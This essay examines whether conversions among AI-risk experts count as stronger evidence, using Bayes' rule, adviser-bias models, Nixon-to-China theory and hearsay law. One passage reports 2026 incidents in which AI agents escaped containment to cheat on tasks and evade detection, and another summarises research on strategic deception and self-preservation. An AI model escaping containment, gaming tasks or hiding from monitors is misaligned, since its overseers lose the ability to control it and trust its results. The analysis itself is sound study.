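# Agreement about AI risk among people who started from opposite views

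## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the method behind almost all current AI. For most of his career, which began in 1986, he gave little thought to the possibility of an AI catastrophe, and when he encountered arguments that one could happen, he accepted the usual reasons for discounting them. He changed his mind over the winter and spring of 2023 and began to warn of the danger in public. His essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes the change as gradual and painful.

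Many people give a reversal like this more weight than another warning from someone who was always worried. The general claim is that agreement between people who started from opposite views is stronger evidence about AI risk than agreement among people who already thought alike. AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who think that chance is high are the concerned, and people who think it is low are the sceptical.

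Anyone who gives extra weight to Bengio's alarm because he used to be calm should also give extra weight to the views of people who have become less alarmed, such as David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

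People already use the claim in everyday reasoning. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed "concerned experts signing letters and quitting their jobs" among the unexpected events that could reasonably raise a person's estimate of the risk. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, describes a friend who found the arguments for concern unconvincing until Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, endorsed them in May 2023. The essay concludes that the friend's view shifted too far. In a forum discussion titled *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, one participant makes a more modest claim, treating Hinton's worry as evidence that the concern isn't silly. That requires only that a sane, technically able person with no obvious stake in frightening people is worried, whereas treating the worry as evidence that the concern is correct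 requires much more.

The idea is older than the debate about AI. The psychologists Petty, Fleming and colleagues describe research in which people expected speakers to argue for their own interest, and trusted both the speaker and the message more when the speaker argued against that interest. In political science, *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) follows a 1985 model by Calvert and argues that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. The psychological research describes what persuades people, but whether it should persuade them needs a separate argument.

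### Why readers fall back on who believes what

Nobody can yet run the experiment that would settle the question. Bengio notes that people have no past experience with machines more intellectually capable than themselves, and so no statistics on what is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that the direct test of a very capable system would be to deploy it where it could do serious harm and watch what it did, which is unacceptable. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as answers on honesty tests, the behaviour of weaker models, or signals inside the network, and then judge how much these show about what the system would do in such a deployment. That judgement has no clear standard of success. In most fields later work exposes bad judgements, but here they might be exposed only by a catastrophe.

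Evidence from existing systems bears on the question, but how far it applies to more capable systems is harder to determine. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, written in September 2026, discusses incidents earlier that year in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment, and responsible experiments on the most dangerous properties may never be able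 to. The evidence also covers only systems available by mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes research that is easier to check, because people can evaluate it through experiments or formal proofs, from the rest, which he calls conceptual. Much of the disagreement between the concerned and the sceptical is conceptual in this sense, because it is about how systems unlike any existing one would behave.

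Readers who can't check the answer themselves rely on who believes what, but the lack of tests also weakens the experts' authority. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* makes this point about Hinton, Bengio and their colleague Yann LeCun, who remained sceptical. They were right about neural networks when most of their field was wrong, which earns them some credit, but like nearly everyone else they failed to foresee the recent pace of progress. The essay concludes that any single expert deserves less weight here than a physicist would on a bomb or a climatologist on warming. A change of mind appeals to readers partly because, unlike an expert's opinion alone, it seems to show that the evidence was strong enough to overcome resistance.

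### Prior, likelihood ratio, leaning and alignment

Suppose a car owner estimates from her car's mileage that there is a 20 percent chance its brake pads are worn. That is her prior, the probability she gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Then the brakes start to squeal. Suppose worn pads squeal 80 percent of the time and good pads squeal 20 percent of the time, because of damp or dust. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 80 divided by 20, or four. Multiplying her prior odds of one to four by this ratio gives even odds, so she should now put the chance at 50 percent. If good pads squealed as often as worn ones, the ratio would be one and the squeal should not change her estimate.

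A leaning is anything that tilts a person toward a conclusion before they weigh the evidence. It can be a prior, a career interest or loyalty to a group. For example, when a driver has her brake pads checked, the mechanic leans toward finding them worn because he earns money from new ones, while she leans the other way because she would rather not pay.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It can fail when the goal that developers specify in training is a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. Similarly, a mechanic told only to stop a car's brakes squealing could bend back the metal tab that makes the noise when a brake pad is thin, and leave the worn pad in place. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a reasonable goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which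 always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Alignment and control are different. Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but a misaligned one might also be controllable if the safeguards around it were good enough. Someone who no longer expects alignment to succeed can therefore still be fairly unworried about catastrophe.

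In the case of AI risk, the evidence is that a sceptic has become concerned or a concerned researcher has become hopeful. For the sceptic, the likelihood ratio is the probability of that change if the risk were high, divided by its probability if the risk were low. Someone whose prior and career both pointed the other way seems unlikely to have changed their mind without good reason, which is the intuition behind the claim. The size of the ratio depends on what else could have changed their mind.

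### Four questions inside "AI risk"

Two people can both put the risk at 4 percent and agree about nothing else. A poll that Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers to his readers shows how. He asks for the probability of four statements, each on the assumption that society and regulation do not change in relevant ways:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
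- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if A happens and then B or C does, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true, treating the two as independent once A has happened. An imaginary respondent who gives A 10 percent, the bracket 80 percent and the failure of defences 50 percent gets a product of 4 percent. So does another who gives them 80, 50 and 10 percent respectively. The first is calm because the technology looks distant and the second because the defences look strong, so a surprising advance in AI should frighten the first far more.

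Bengio's statements cover deliberate misuse as well as misalignment, and they leave out what anyone ought to do. For comparing people who change their minds, a slightly different division works better:

1. Timing: how soon will very capable AI arrive?
2. Goals: would it have goals that we did not intend?
3. Containment: could we correct or contain it?
4. Policy: what should be done?

Timing, goals and containment are questions of fact about the future. A person's position on policy also depends on their values and on what they count as caution. Bengio's essay on changing his mind recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the probability at about 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and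 take precautions. Still, disagreements over AI policy often begin as disagreements over facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments by leading optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast, found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions and only secondarily about morals.

Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives a rough picture of how opinion divides on each question. The experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and four of the statements match the questions fairly well. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

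| Question | Statement | Agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Goals | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Containment | We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Policy | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

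The two groups disagree most about whether people could switch AI off and least about whether it will have goals of its own. The sample was small, since about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and safety researchers made up only 9 percent of respondents, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field also found that the answers tend to be correlated. People who see AI as a tool are more likely to think they can switch it off and that others overstate the danger. This is why listeners so easily assume that someone who has changed their mind on one question has changed it on all of them.

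Suppose Ines builds warehouse robots and Walter studies productivity. Until last month, Walter thought AI systems would do as their makers intended. He now agrees with Ines that nobody knows how to ensure this. Ines expects AI that outperforms people at almost everything within five years, doubts that anyone could shut it down, and wants development to stop. Walter expects such systems in fifty years, thinks ordinary monitoring will catch the faults long before then, and wants little beyond regular audits. She puts AI risk at 30 percent and he puts it at 1 percent. A newspaper could truthfully report that a sceptic had changed his mind about alignment, but many readers would wrongly conclude that Walter now fears extinction.

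Real opponents have been in much the same position. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement from late 2025 by writers of two rival forecasts. The three from the AI 2027 side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. The two from the other side expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved and wanted more transparency and independent audits. They disagreed about containment, since the AI 2027 writers expect safeguards other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, while the other two trust those safeguards more.

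One person can also be both hopeful and alarmed about AI, because a safe design can exist without the world adopting it. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he saw a technical route to safe AI. In September he said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

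### The five premises

None of the five writers in the Asterisk statement had changed sides. They had gone looking for near-term disagreements and were surprised to find so few. For a change of mind to carry extra weight, more has to be true:

1. The person really started on the other side.
2. The person really changed their mind.
3. Evidence or argument caused the change.
4. The person did not merely repeat others.
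5. Nobody picked the person out because they had changed.

Someone started on the other side if they held the opposite view on the same question. In May 2023, Hinton told an audience that he had long thought computer models were weaker than the human brain (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). That bears on the timing of AI risk, but we can't infer from it what he used to think about goals or containment. Other apparent sceptics may have had no view to give up. In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gain control. Someone who has never met an argument hasn't rejected it, so we learn less when they first encounter it than when someone gives up a considered objection.

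A change of mind is a shift in what a person believes, while disclosure is a public statement of a view the person already held in private. The two can look identical from outside, for instance when an employee leaves a company and starts to speak about its dangers. Disclosure still reveals what an insider thinks, but the insider may never have been a sceptic.

The cause of a change of view matters because people also change their minds for reasons unconnected with the truth, such as a new employer, new friends or a frightening demonstration. Carlsmith describes a common pattern in which people try a new model, such as GPT-4, and many who were unworried become much more worried. That is a sensible response if the model was better than they had expected, but if they had already expected a model that good, trying it affected their feelings without giving them new information.

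Shared evidence means the same facts, texts or conversations reaching several people, so that their agreement partly repeats one source and counting each person separately overstates the support. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in safety research, where results rest on common assumptions and methods. Someone who adds up those results as though they were independent can reach a badly overconfident conclusion even if every result is correct. Ten sceptics who came round after reading the same essay may have only one argument between them, and if it has a flaw that none of them could see, it misled all ten.

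The last premise concerns whom the observer interviews. If 4 percent of 500 sceptical researchers and 4 percent of 500 concerned researchers switch sides in a given year for no good reason, there will be twenty converts in each direction. A journalist who interviews only the twenty who became concerned can write a striking article in which every story is true, and another journalist can do the same with the twenty who became sceptical. Neither article would include the 960 researchers who didn't switch.

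## Why a conclusion reached against one's own leaning can count for more

Suppose Walter, the productivity researcher who put AI risk at 1 percent, tells a newspaper that he now thinks the risk is serious. Ines, the robot builder who has worried for years, tells the newspaper the same thing. To work out how much each statement should change her estimate of the risk, a reader needs one fixed claim to test. Here, "serious" means that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people take much stronger precautions than they take today. Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that this claim is true.

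She can use the same rule as the car owner with the squealing brakes, which is Bayes' rule in odds form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report if serious) / P(report if not serious)

A 10 percent chance means odds of one to nine. Walter follows the evidence but moves slowly, so suppose he would announce concern with probability 0.40 if the risk is serious and 0.05 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.05, or 8. The reader's odds become eight to nine, so she should put the chance at about 47 percent.

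Ines would voice concern with probability 0.95 if the risk is serious and 0.80 if it is not. Her ratio is about 1.19, which raises the reader's probability that the risk is serious from 10 percent to 12 percent. Ines may well know more about AI than Walter does, but her warning moves the reader less because the reader would have expected it either way.

Adding more people like Ines helps little. If ten of them independently gave the same warning, their combined ratio would be 1.1875 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 5.6. That would raise the reader's estimate to 38 percent, still lower than it would be after hearing Walter alone. It would take thirteen such people to outweigh him, and more if they shared any evidence.

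The same arithmetic applies to good news. Suppose Ines must either warn or say that she has stopped worrying. She would say the latter with probability 0.05 if the risk is serious and 0.20 if it isn't, so her saying it should divide the reader's odds of serious risk by four and lower the reader's estimate to just under 3 percent. Anyone who discounts Ines's warnings because she always worries has to take her reassurance seriously for the same reason.

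These figures are illustrative, and the result depends most on the 0.05. If one in ten sceptics like Walter would become concerned even though the risk wasn't serious, his ratio drops to 4 and the reader ends at 31 percent. If one in five would, it drops to 2 and she ends at 18 percent. She can't judge how much weight to give Walter's announcement without knowing how often sceptics change their minds for bad reasons.

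### How a leaning changes what advice means

The best-known formal treatment of the idea comes from political science. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) asked how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) developed a version of Calvert's model that is simple enough to work through by hand.

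A minister must decide whether to go ahead with a project. Its quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and +10, and her adviser can see the quality but she can't. The adviser adds his own leaning to the quality and recommends the project if the total is above zero. An adviser with a leaning of −6 dislikes the project, so he recommends it only if its quality is above 6. An adviser with a leaning of +6 recommends it unless its quality is below −6. The minister knows their leanings and can work out what their advice implies:

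| Adviser's leaning | How often he recommends the project | Average quality if he recommends it | Average quality if he advises against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 20% | 8 | −2 |
| +6 | 80% | 2 | −8 |

In general, if quality runs from −t to t and the adviser's leaning is a, the average quality is (t − a)/2 after a recommendation and −(t + a)/2 after a warning. A recommendation therefore implies much higher quality when it comes from the hostile adviser than from the friendly one, and a warning implies much lower quality when it comes from the friendly adviser.

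Letterie and Swank show that the minister's most useful adviser is one whose leaning matches hers exactly, rather than an opponent, because he objects precisely when she would if she knew what he knows. The hostile adviser's advice can make no difference to her decision. Suppose she has a leaning of +3, so that without advice she would go ahead. If he recommends the project, she goes ahead. If he advises against it, she infers an average quality of −2, adds her own 3, gets a positive total and still goes ahead. Calvert likewise found that a rational decision maker should sometimes practise selective exposure, which means favouring sources that already lean her way. In *A Spatial Theory of News Consumption and Electoral Competition*, Chan and Suen (2005) similarly find that rational voters choose news sources with positions close to their own.

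The models therefore support giving extra weight to a surprising recommendation once someone has made it, which is a narrower claim than "listen to the other side". On this account, a sceptical reader has good reason to follow sceptics like Walter, because she would take notice if they became alarmed, and a concerned reader has good reason to follow people like Ines.

The models also assume that the minister knows each adviser's leaning, and that all advisers are equally competent and know the project's quality exactly. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) drops the assumption of equal competence. In that paper, a leader can consult an adviser who shares her politics or a better-informed one who is more biased, and she eventually replaces the better-informed adviser if he becomes biased enough. The assumption of exact knowledge is a bigger problem for AI risk,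 because nobody can see the answer. Walter and Ines both have only partial evidence, so even a reader who knows their leanings perfectly can infer only that the evidence looked strong to Walter.

Knight and Chiang (2008) include this kind of noise in their model of newspaper endorsements in *Media Bias and Influence*. Each newspaper gets an imperfect signal of which presidential candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if the signal exceeds the newspaper's own threshold. If the threshold is p standard deviations above the midpoint, a Democratic endorsement moves a rational voter in proportion to φ(p)/(1 − Φ(p)), where φ(p) is the height of the normal curve at p and 1 − Φ(p) is the area under the curve to the right of p. For a left-leaning newspaper with a threshold of −1, this is 0.29. For a right-leaning newspaper with a threshold of +1, it is 1.53, about five times as much.

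Knight and Chiang then checked whether American voters behave this way. They used daily surveys of 32,014 people before the 2000 and 2004 elections, comparing readers interviewed before and after their newspaper's endorsement. In 2000 the least credible endorsements were the New York Times's for Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News's for George W. Bush, and Brown University (2011) reports that each won over less than 1 percent of the newspaper's readers. Surprising endorsements shifted up to 3 percent, according to the Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008). Voters therefore seem to give less weight to endorsements that match a newspaper's leaning. The study couldn't address whether the candidates who received surprising endorsements were better choices for president.

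### Surprising reports that say little

The newspaper article could also include a columnist who has mocked worries about AI for years, but who enjoys upsetting his readers and reverses himself on something every few months. He would announce concern with probability 0.10 if the risk is serious and 0.08 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of his announcement is therefore only 1.25, even though it surprises people about as much as Walter's does.

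The third column below shows how often the reader should expect each report before she knows whether the risk is serious. It is the average of the two probabilities, weighted by her prior of 10 percent.

| Report | If serious / if not | Expected overall | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter becomes concerned | 0.40 / 0.05 | 8.5% | 8 | 47% |
| The columnist becomes concerned | 0.10 / 0.08 | 8.2% | 1.25 | 12% |
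| Ines stays concerned | 0.95 / 0.80 | 81.5% | 1.19 | 12% |

Walter's report and the columnist's are almost equally unlikely, yet one counts for more than six times as much as the other. An improbable report is surprising, but it is informative only if it was much more probable under one answer than under the other. News coverage of a reversal usually conveys the surprise, but readers also need to know what sort of person changed their mind.

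Someone who tends to agree with whoever spoke to him last will change sides often, for reasons that have little to do with the risk. His surprising conclusions, like a contrarian's, are therefore weak evidence. A useful check is how often a person has changed his mind about other things and how those changes turned out.

Often the reader won't know whether a convert is more like Walter or the columnist. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should average their probabilities before dividing. The averages are 0.25 if the risk is serious and 0.065 if it isn't, a ratio of about 3.8, which raises her probability that the risk is serious to 30 percent.

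The most informative convert is someone who strongly resisted the conclusion but whom good evidence could still have persuaded. A stronger leaning therefore does not always make a change of mind more informative. Someone who gives a claim a probability of zero can never raise it by Bayes' rule, whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If they become concerned anyway, something other than a rational response to evidence must have moved them. In Letterie and Swank's model, an adviser whose leaning is too extreme provides no usable information, because he would give the same advice at every level of quality.

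### What Nixon's trip to China shows

Richard Nixon built a reputation as an anti-communist in the 1950s and 1960s, then opened relations with communist China in the early 1970s. The usual explanation is that voters would have suspected a more left-wing president of being soft on communism, but trusted Nixon to have a good reason. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) modeled this explanation in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* Their other examples include the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, who gave up Sinai for a treaty with Egypt after long opposing trading land for peace, and Carlos Menem, a Peronist president who brought in market reforms in Argentina.

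A 1995 working version sets out two forms of the model. In the simpler one, a leader knows something about the circumstances that voters don't. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that circumstances favour a left-wing policy, a 20 percent chance that they favour a right-wing policy and a 60 percent chance that they favour neither. A left-wing leader proposes the left-wing policy when circumstances favour it and, because of her own preferences, also when they favour neither. Voters who hear her propose it therefore think there is only a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent, chance that circumstances call for it, and they vote it down. She proposes the right-wing policy only when circumstances favour it, so when she does, voters are certain that she is right and approve it.

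This result depends on three conditions. The leader's leaning has to be strong enough to decide her proposal in ordinary circumstances but weak enough for extreme circumstances to overcome it. Each extreme also has to have less than a one-in-three chance, or voters would believe even the expected proposals. A 1997 version adds the corollary that reversals should be rare, because the circumstances that produce them are rare.

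In the model, voters reject the left-wing leader's left-wing proposal even when it is the right one, which Cukierman and Tommasi compare to crying wolf. People would likewise discount warnings from a researcher like Ines, who had always thought AI was dangerous, even if she turned out to be correct, so their giving her warnings little weight is no evidence that she is wrong.

The other form of the model, in which the leader faces an election, offers less support for the general claim than the paper's title suggests. In this version, the leader's party also changes position for internal reasons, and voters can't tell those changes from responses to circumstances. A left-wing party that moves right gains votes because it is closer to the centre, but loses some because voters infer that circumstances favour right-wing policies, and so perhaps the right-wing party. It gains votes overall only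 if internal politics varies more than circumstances do, and in that case voters learn relatively little from the move. A reversal can therefore succeed politically without being strong evidence, and a convert's views may not be strong evidence just because they attract a large audience.

In both forms, the leader has observed the circumstances, and her proposal commits her to a policy. A researcher who signs a statement about AI has observed only part of the evidence and commits himself to much less. The historical cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Cukierman and Tommasi themselves point to Margaret Thatcher, whose privatisations were what her party's supporters would have expected.

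Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish policy questions that depend on information, where everyone could agree once they knew the facts, from those that depend on values, where agreement is impossible. In their account, politicians know which kind they are facing and voters don't. A right-wing president who backs a left-wing policy can credibly signal that it is desirable, because his values would have led him to oppose it. If Walter said only that AI development should stop, a reader couldn't tell whether he had learned something about the technology or had come to care more about caution. She would learn more if he said which of his factual beliefs had changed.

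### Statements against interest

American courts normally refuse to hear second-hand accounts of what someone said outside the courtroom, but they make an exception for statements that damage the speaker. Under the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the statement must be one that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it, because it exposed them to a criminal charge, a lawsuit or a financial loss. The assumption behind the rule, quoted in a report by New Jersey Courts, is that people don't make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

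The U.S. Supreme Court considered how far this goes in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in suitcases in a car driven by Reginald Harris. Harris confessed to transporting it but told a federal agent that it belonged to Williamson. He then refused to testify, and the agent repeated his statements at Williamson's trial. The Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest covers only the remarks that damage the speaker. Harris gave up his main defence when he admitted knowing what was in the suitcases, but he risked little by naming Williamson and may have hoped for a shorter sentence. The Court reasoned that a confession doesn't make the rest of the story more credible, because mixing in some truth is an effective way to lie.

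Statements about AI often need the same treatment. The head of an AI company might say that the technology could kill everyone and that only a careful company like hers should build it. The warning seems to go against her interest, but the second claim serves it and deserves no extra credit for being made alongside the warning. Even the warning may help her, since it implies that her product is extraordinarily powerful. The Court made a similar point about context. The statement "Sam and I went to Joe's house" sounds harmless until the listener knows what happened there.

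Justice Ginsburg would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the cocaine, so admitting some involvement did him little further harm, and he portrayed Williamson as the more important criminal. Some people who change their minds about AI also give up little. A sceptic who said that no machine would write a publishable proof, and who concedes the point after one has done so, gives up a position he could no longer defend, so his concession adds hardly any evidence beyond the proof itself.

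The legal rule gives only limited support to the general claim. It governs whether a jury may hear a statement, but the jury still decides whether to believe it. In criminal cases, judges must also look for corroboration, considering all the circumstances in which the person spoke and any evidence for or against the statement. The Supreme Court traced the rule to a "common sense notion" and cited no measurement of how often such statements are true.

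More importantly, the rule is about sincerity. Harris knew first-hand whether he had carried cocaine, so if he was sincere he was very probably right. Walter has no such knowledge of what future AI systems will do. If he loses friends and consulting work over his announcement, the reader can be more confident that he means it, but he could still be mistaken.

### Working back from the size of a shift

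So far the reader has had only a yes or a no to work with. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a review of economic models of the news, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) explain that when a source reduces a detailed signal to a verdict, such as an endorsement, its leaning affects which information survives, and neither a biased source nor a centrist one is better for every purpose. But if a source reports a number and always shifts it by the same amount, a listener who knows the amount can subtract it and recover the original signal. Readers can do something similar when people state their probabilities before and after changing their minds, because they can account for where each person started.

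Say Walter tells the newspaper that he has gone from 1 percent to 20 percent. One percent is odds of 1 to 99 and 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, so his odds have grown by a factor of 99/4, or about 25. If he reasons by Bayes' rule, he has seen evidence about 25 times as likely if the risk is serious as if it isn't. A reader who trusted this completely, and who hadn't already seen the same evidence, could multiply her own odds by the same factor and go from 10 percent to 73 percent.

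A shift's size in percentage points is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence behind it. Someone who goes from 60 percent to 80 percent has moved about as many points as Walter but needs evidence with a ratio of only 2.7. The method also works for people who become more hopeful. David Dalrymple's drop from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent implies evidence with a ratio of between about 8 and 19 against extinction, if he was reasoning by Bayes' rule.

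Agreement on a number can mislead. Suppose a colleague of Ines's has come down from 80 percent to 20 percent, while Walter has gone up from 1 percent to 20 percent. The newspaper reports that two people from opposite camps now agree on 20 percent, which sounds like strong support for that figure. But the colleague's shift implies a ratio of 16 against serious risk, and Walter's implies a ratio of 25 in favour. If they had seen separate evidence, the two ratios would nearly cancel, leaving about 1.5 in favour and moving the reader from 10 percent to 15 percent. If they had seen the same evidence, at least one of them must have misread it or they disagree about what it shows, because the same evidence read the same way can't move one rational person up and another down.

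All of this assumes that Walter started with a probability that reflected what he knew and then updated it correctly on the new evidence. A frightening conversation might lead him to treat evidence with a ratio of 5 as though it had a ratio of 25, and a reader who relied on the calculation would then overreact too. His 1 percent may also have been careless, if he gave it before he had heard the arguments.

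Stated numbers are also unreliable, especially small ones. Many people say "1 percent" when they mean "very unlikely". If Walter's real starting point was 3 percent, the implied ratio falls from 25 to 8, and if it was 0.1 percent, the ratio rises to about 250. A reader could rarely tell these starting points apart by talking to him. It is safer to treat the ratio as a rough indication of whether he has seen a little evidence or a lot, and to give it less weight than the arithmetic suggests.

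### Readers who can judge the argument themselves

If Walter's new view rests on an argument, a reader could read the argument instead of relying on Walter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made the general case for this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In his example, a sidewalk is usually slippery while a sprinkler is running, and the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night. Knowing that it is night is therefore some evidence about whether the sidewalk is slippery. But someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the sidewalk from the time of day.

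Expert opinion works the same way in Yudkowsky's account. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts tend to notice them and accept the claim. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. A reader who fully understands the arguments learns nothing more about whether the claim is true from the expert's belief. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). If that held for AI risk, such a reader should ignore who had changed their minds.

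The worked example can show when this holds. Suppose there is a 0.80 chance that some argument for concern can survive expert scrutiny if the risk is serious, and a 0.10 chance if it isn't. If there is such an argument, Walter has a 0.50 chance of finding it and announcing his concern. Otherwise he stays quiet. His probabilities of announcing concern are then 0.40 and 0.05, as before. If a reader can check the argument without error and learns that it survives scrutiny, that alone raises her probability of serious risk from 10 percent to 47 percent, and Walter's announcement gives her no further evidence.

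Now suppose that she is a less reliable judge, and is right about an argument only 70 percent of the time. She reads the argument and finds it convincing, but because she might be wrong, she raises her estimate only to about 17 percent. Then she hears that Walter has changed his mind. She learns from this that the argument does survive scrutiny, and raises her estimate to 47 percent. Most of the increase comes from hearing about Walter.

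Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can stop relying on authority altogether. A good expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a step in the argument may take intuitions built up over decades. One commenter on the essay doubted that the ideal case is common, because few fields produce complete technical arguments for an audience able to follow them, and what people publish is often a small part of what convinced them. Another commenter thought people usually defer too much when they could partly assess the arguments themselves, while a third thought people overrate their ability to follow technical arguments and so fall for persuasive cranks.

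AI risk is far from the ideal case. The forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that early arguments for a "fast take-off", a very rapid jump in AI capability, had significant gaps because their proponents hadn't addressed many possible counterarguments. It says a number of people became more sympathetic to a slower take-off once others had published those counterarguments. Someone who read the early case carefully and found no mistake in it would still have been missing much of what mattered. But experts face the same difficulty. If Walter judges arguments about future AI no better than the reader does, he can tell her only that another fallible person with the opposite leaning found this one convincing. The value of his endorsement depends on how much better he judges this kind of argument than she does.

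Even a reader who tries to judge only the argument may be influenced by who is making it. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues showed 727 American adults one of three clips from a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who once campaigned against genetically modified crops and now supports them. In the first clip, Lynas argued for the crops. In the second, he also described his old beliefs and said he had abandoned them, and in the third he explained how he changed his mind. Viewers of either conversion clip rated his arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than viewers of the first clip did, and people who rated the arguments stronger tended to view the crops more favourably. His perceived credibility contributed almost nothing to the effect.

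The experiment can't show that the conversion itself made the arguments seem stronger. Lynas rebutted his old objections in the conversion clips, which could have had the same effect whoever was speaking, and 54 percent of those who saw the plain clip also said that he had changed his mind. But if a conversion does make the same arguments seem stronger, the reader's judgment of Walter's argument already includes some credit for his change of mind, and she would count it twice by adding more.

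## Opposed starting points are not the same as independent evidence

When two people from opposite camps come to agree, the same demonstration may have changed both their minds. Treating their agreement as two pieces of evidence would then count that demonstration twice. People also use "convergence" for several patterns that provide very different amounts of evidence.

In a conversion, one person adopts the other side's conclusion. Walter's estimate rises from 1 percent to 30 percent, which has been Ines's estimate for years. Only Walter has changed his mind, so that change is the only new information in their agreement, and a reader can weigh it like any other sceptic's.

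In a compromise, both people move and end up closer together. Suppose Ruth, who campaigns to halt AI development, lowers her estimate of the risk from 90 percent to 50 percent, while Walter raises his from 1 percent to 20 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 89 percentage points to 30. Walter's change is evidence that the risk is higher and Ruth's is evidence that it is lower, even though two opponents changing their minds looks more impressive than one.

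In a partial agreement, two people accept the same claim within an argument but still disagree overall, as the rival forecasters in Asterisk did about alignment. Suppose Walter estimates AI risk at 0.25 percent by multiplying three probabilities: 50 percent that very capable AI arrives this century, 20 percent that it would have goals nobody intended, and 2.5 percent that people would then fail to contain it. Ines persuades him to raise the probability of unintended goals to 80 percent. He has given up most of what he used to say about alignment, but his estimate of AI risk is still only 1 percent.

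How much Walter's concession should affect a reader depends on her own figures. If she gives 50 percent to arrival, 40 percent to unintended goals and 50 percent to failed containment, her overall estimate is 10 percent. Even if Walter made her certain that AI would have unintended goals, her estimate would rise only to 25 percent, because he has told her nothing about arrival or containment.

### Why shared evidence moves people in the same direction

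A piece of evidence can't produce a compromise by raising one person's odds and lowering the other's if it has the same likelihood ratio for both. Let L be the likelihood ratio of some piece of evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, Walter and Ruth each multiply their old odds of a catastrophe by L. If L is greater than one, both their odds go up, and if it is less than one, both go down. Their starting points affect how many percentage points each of them moves, but not the direction.

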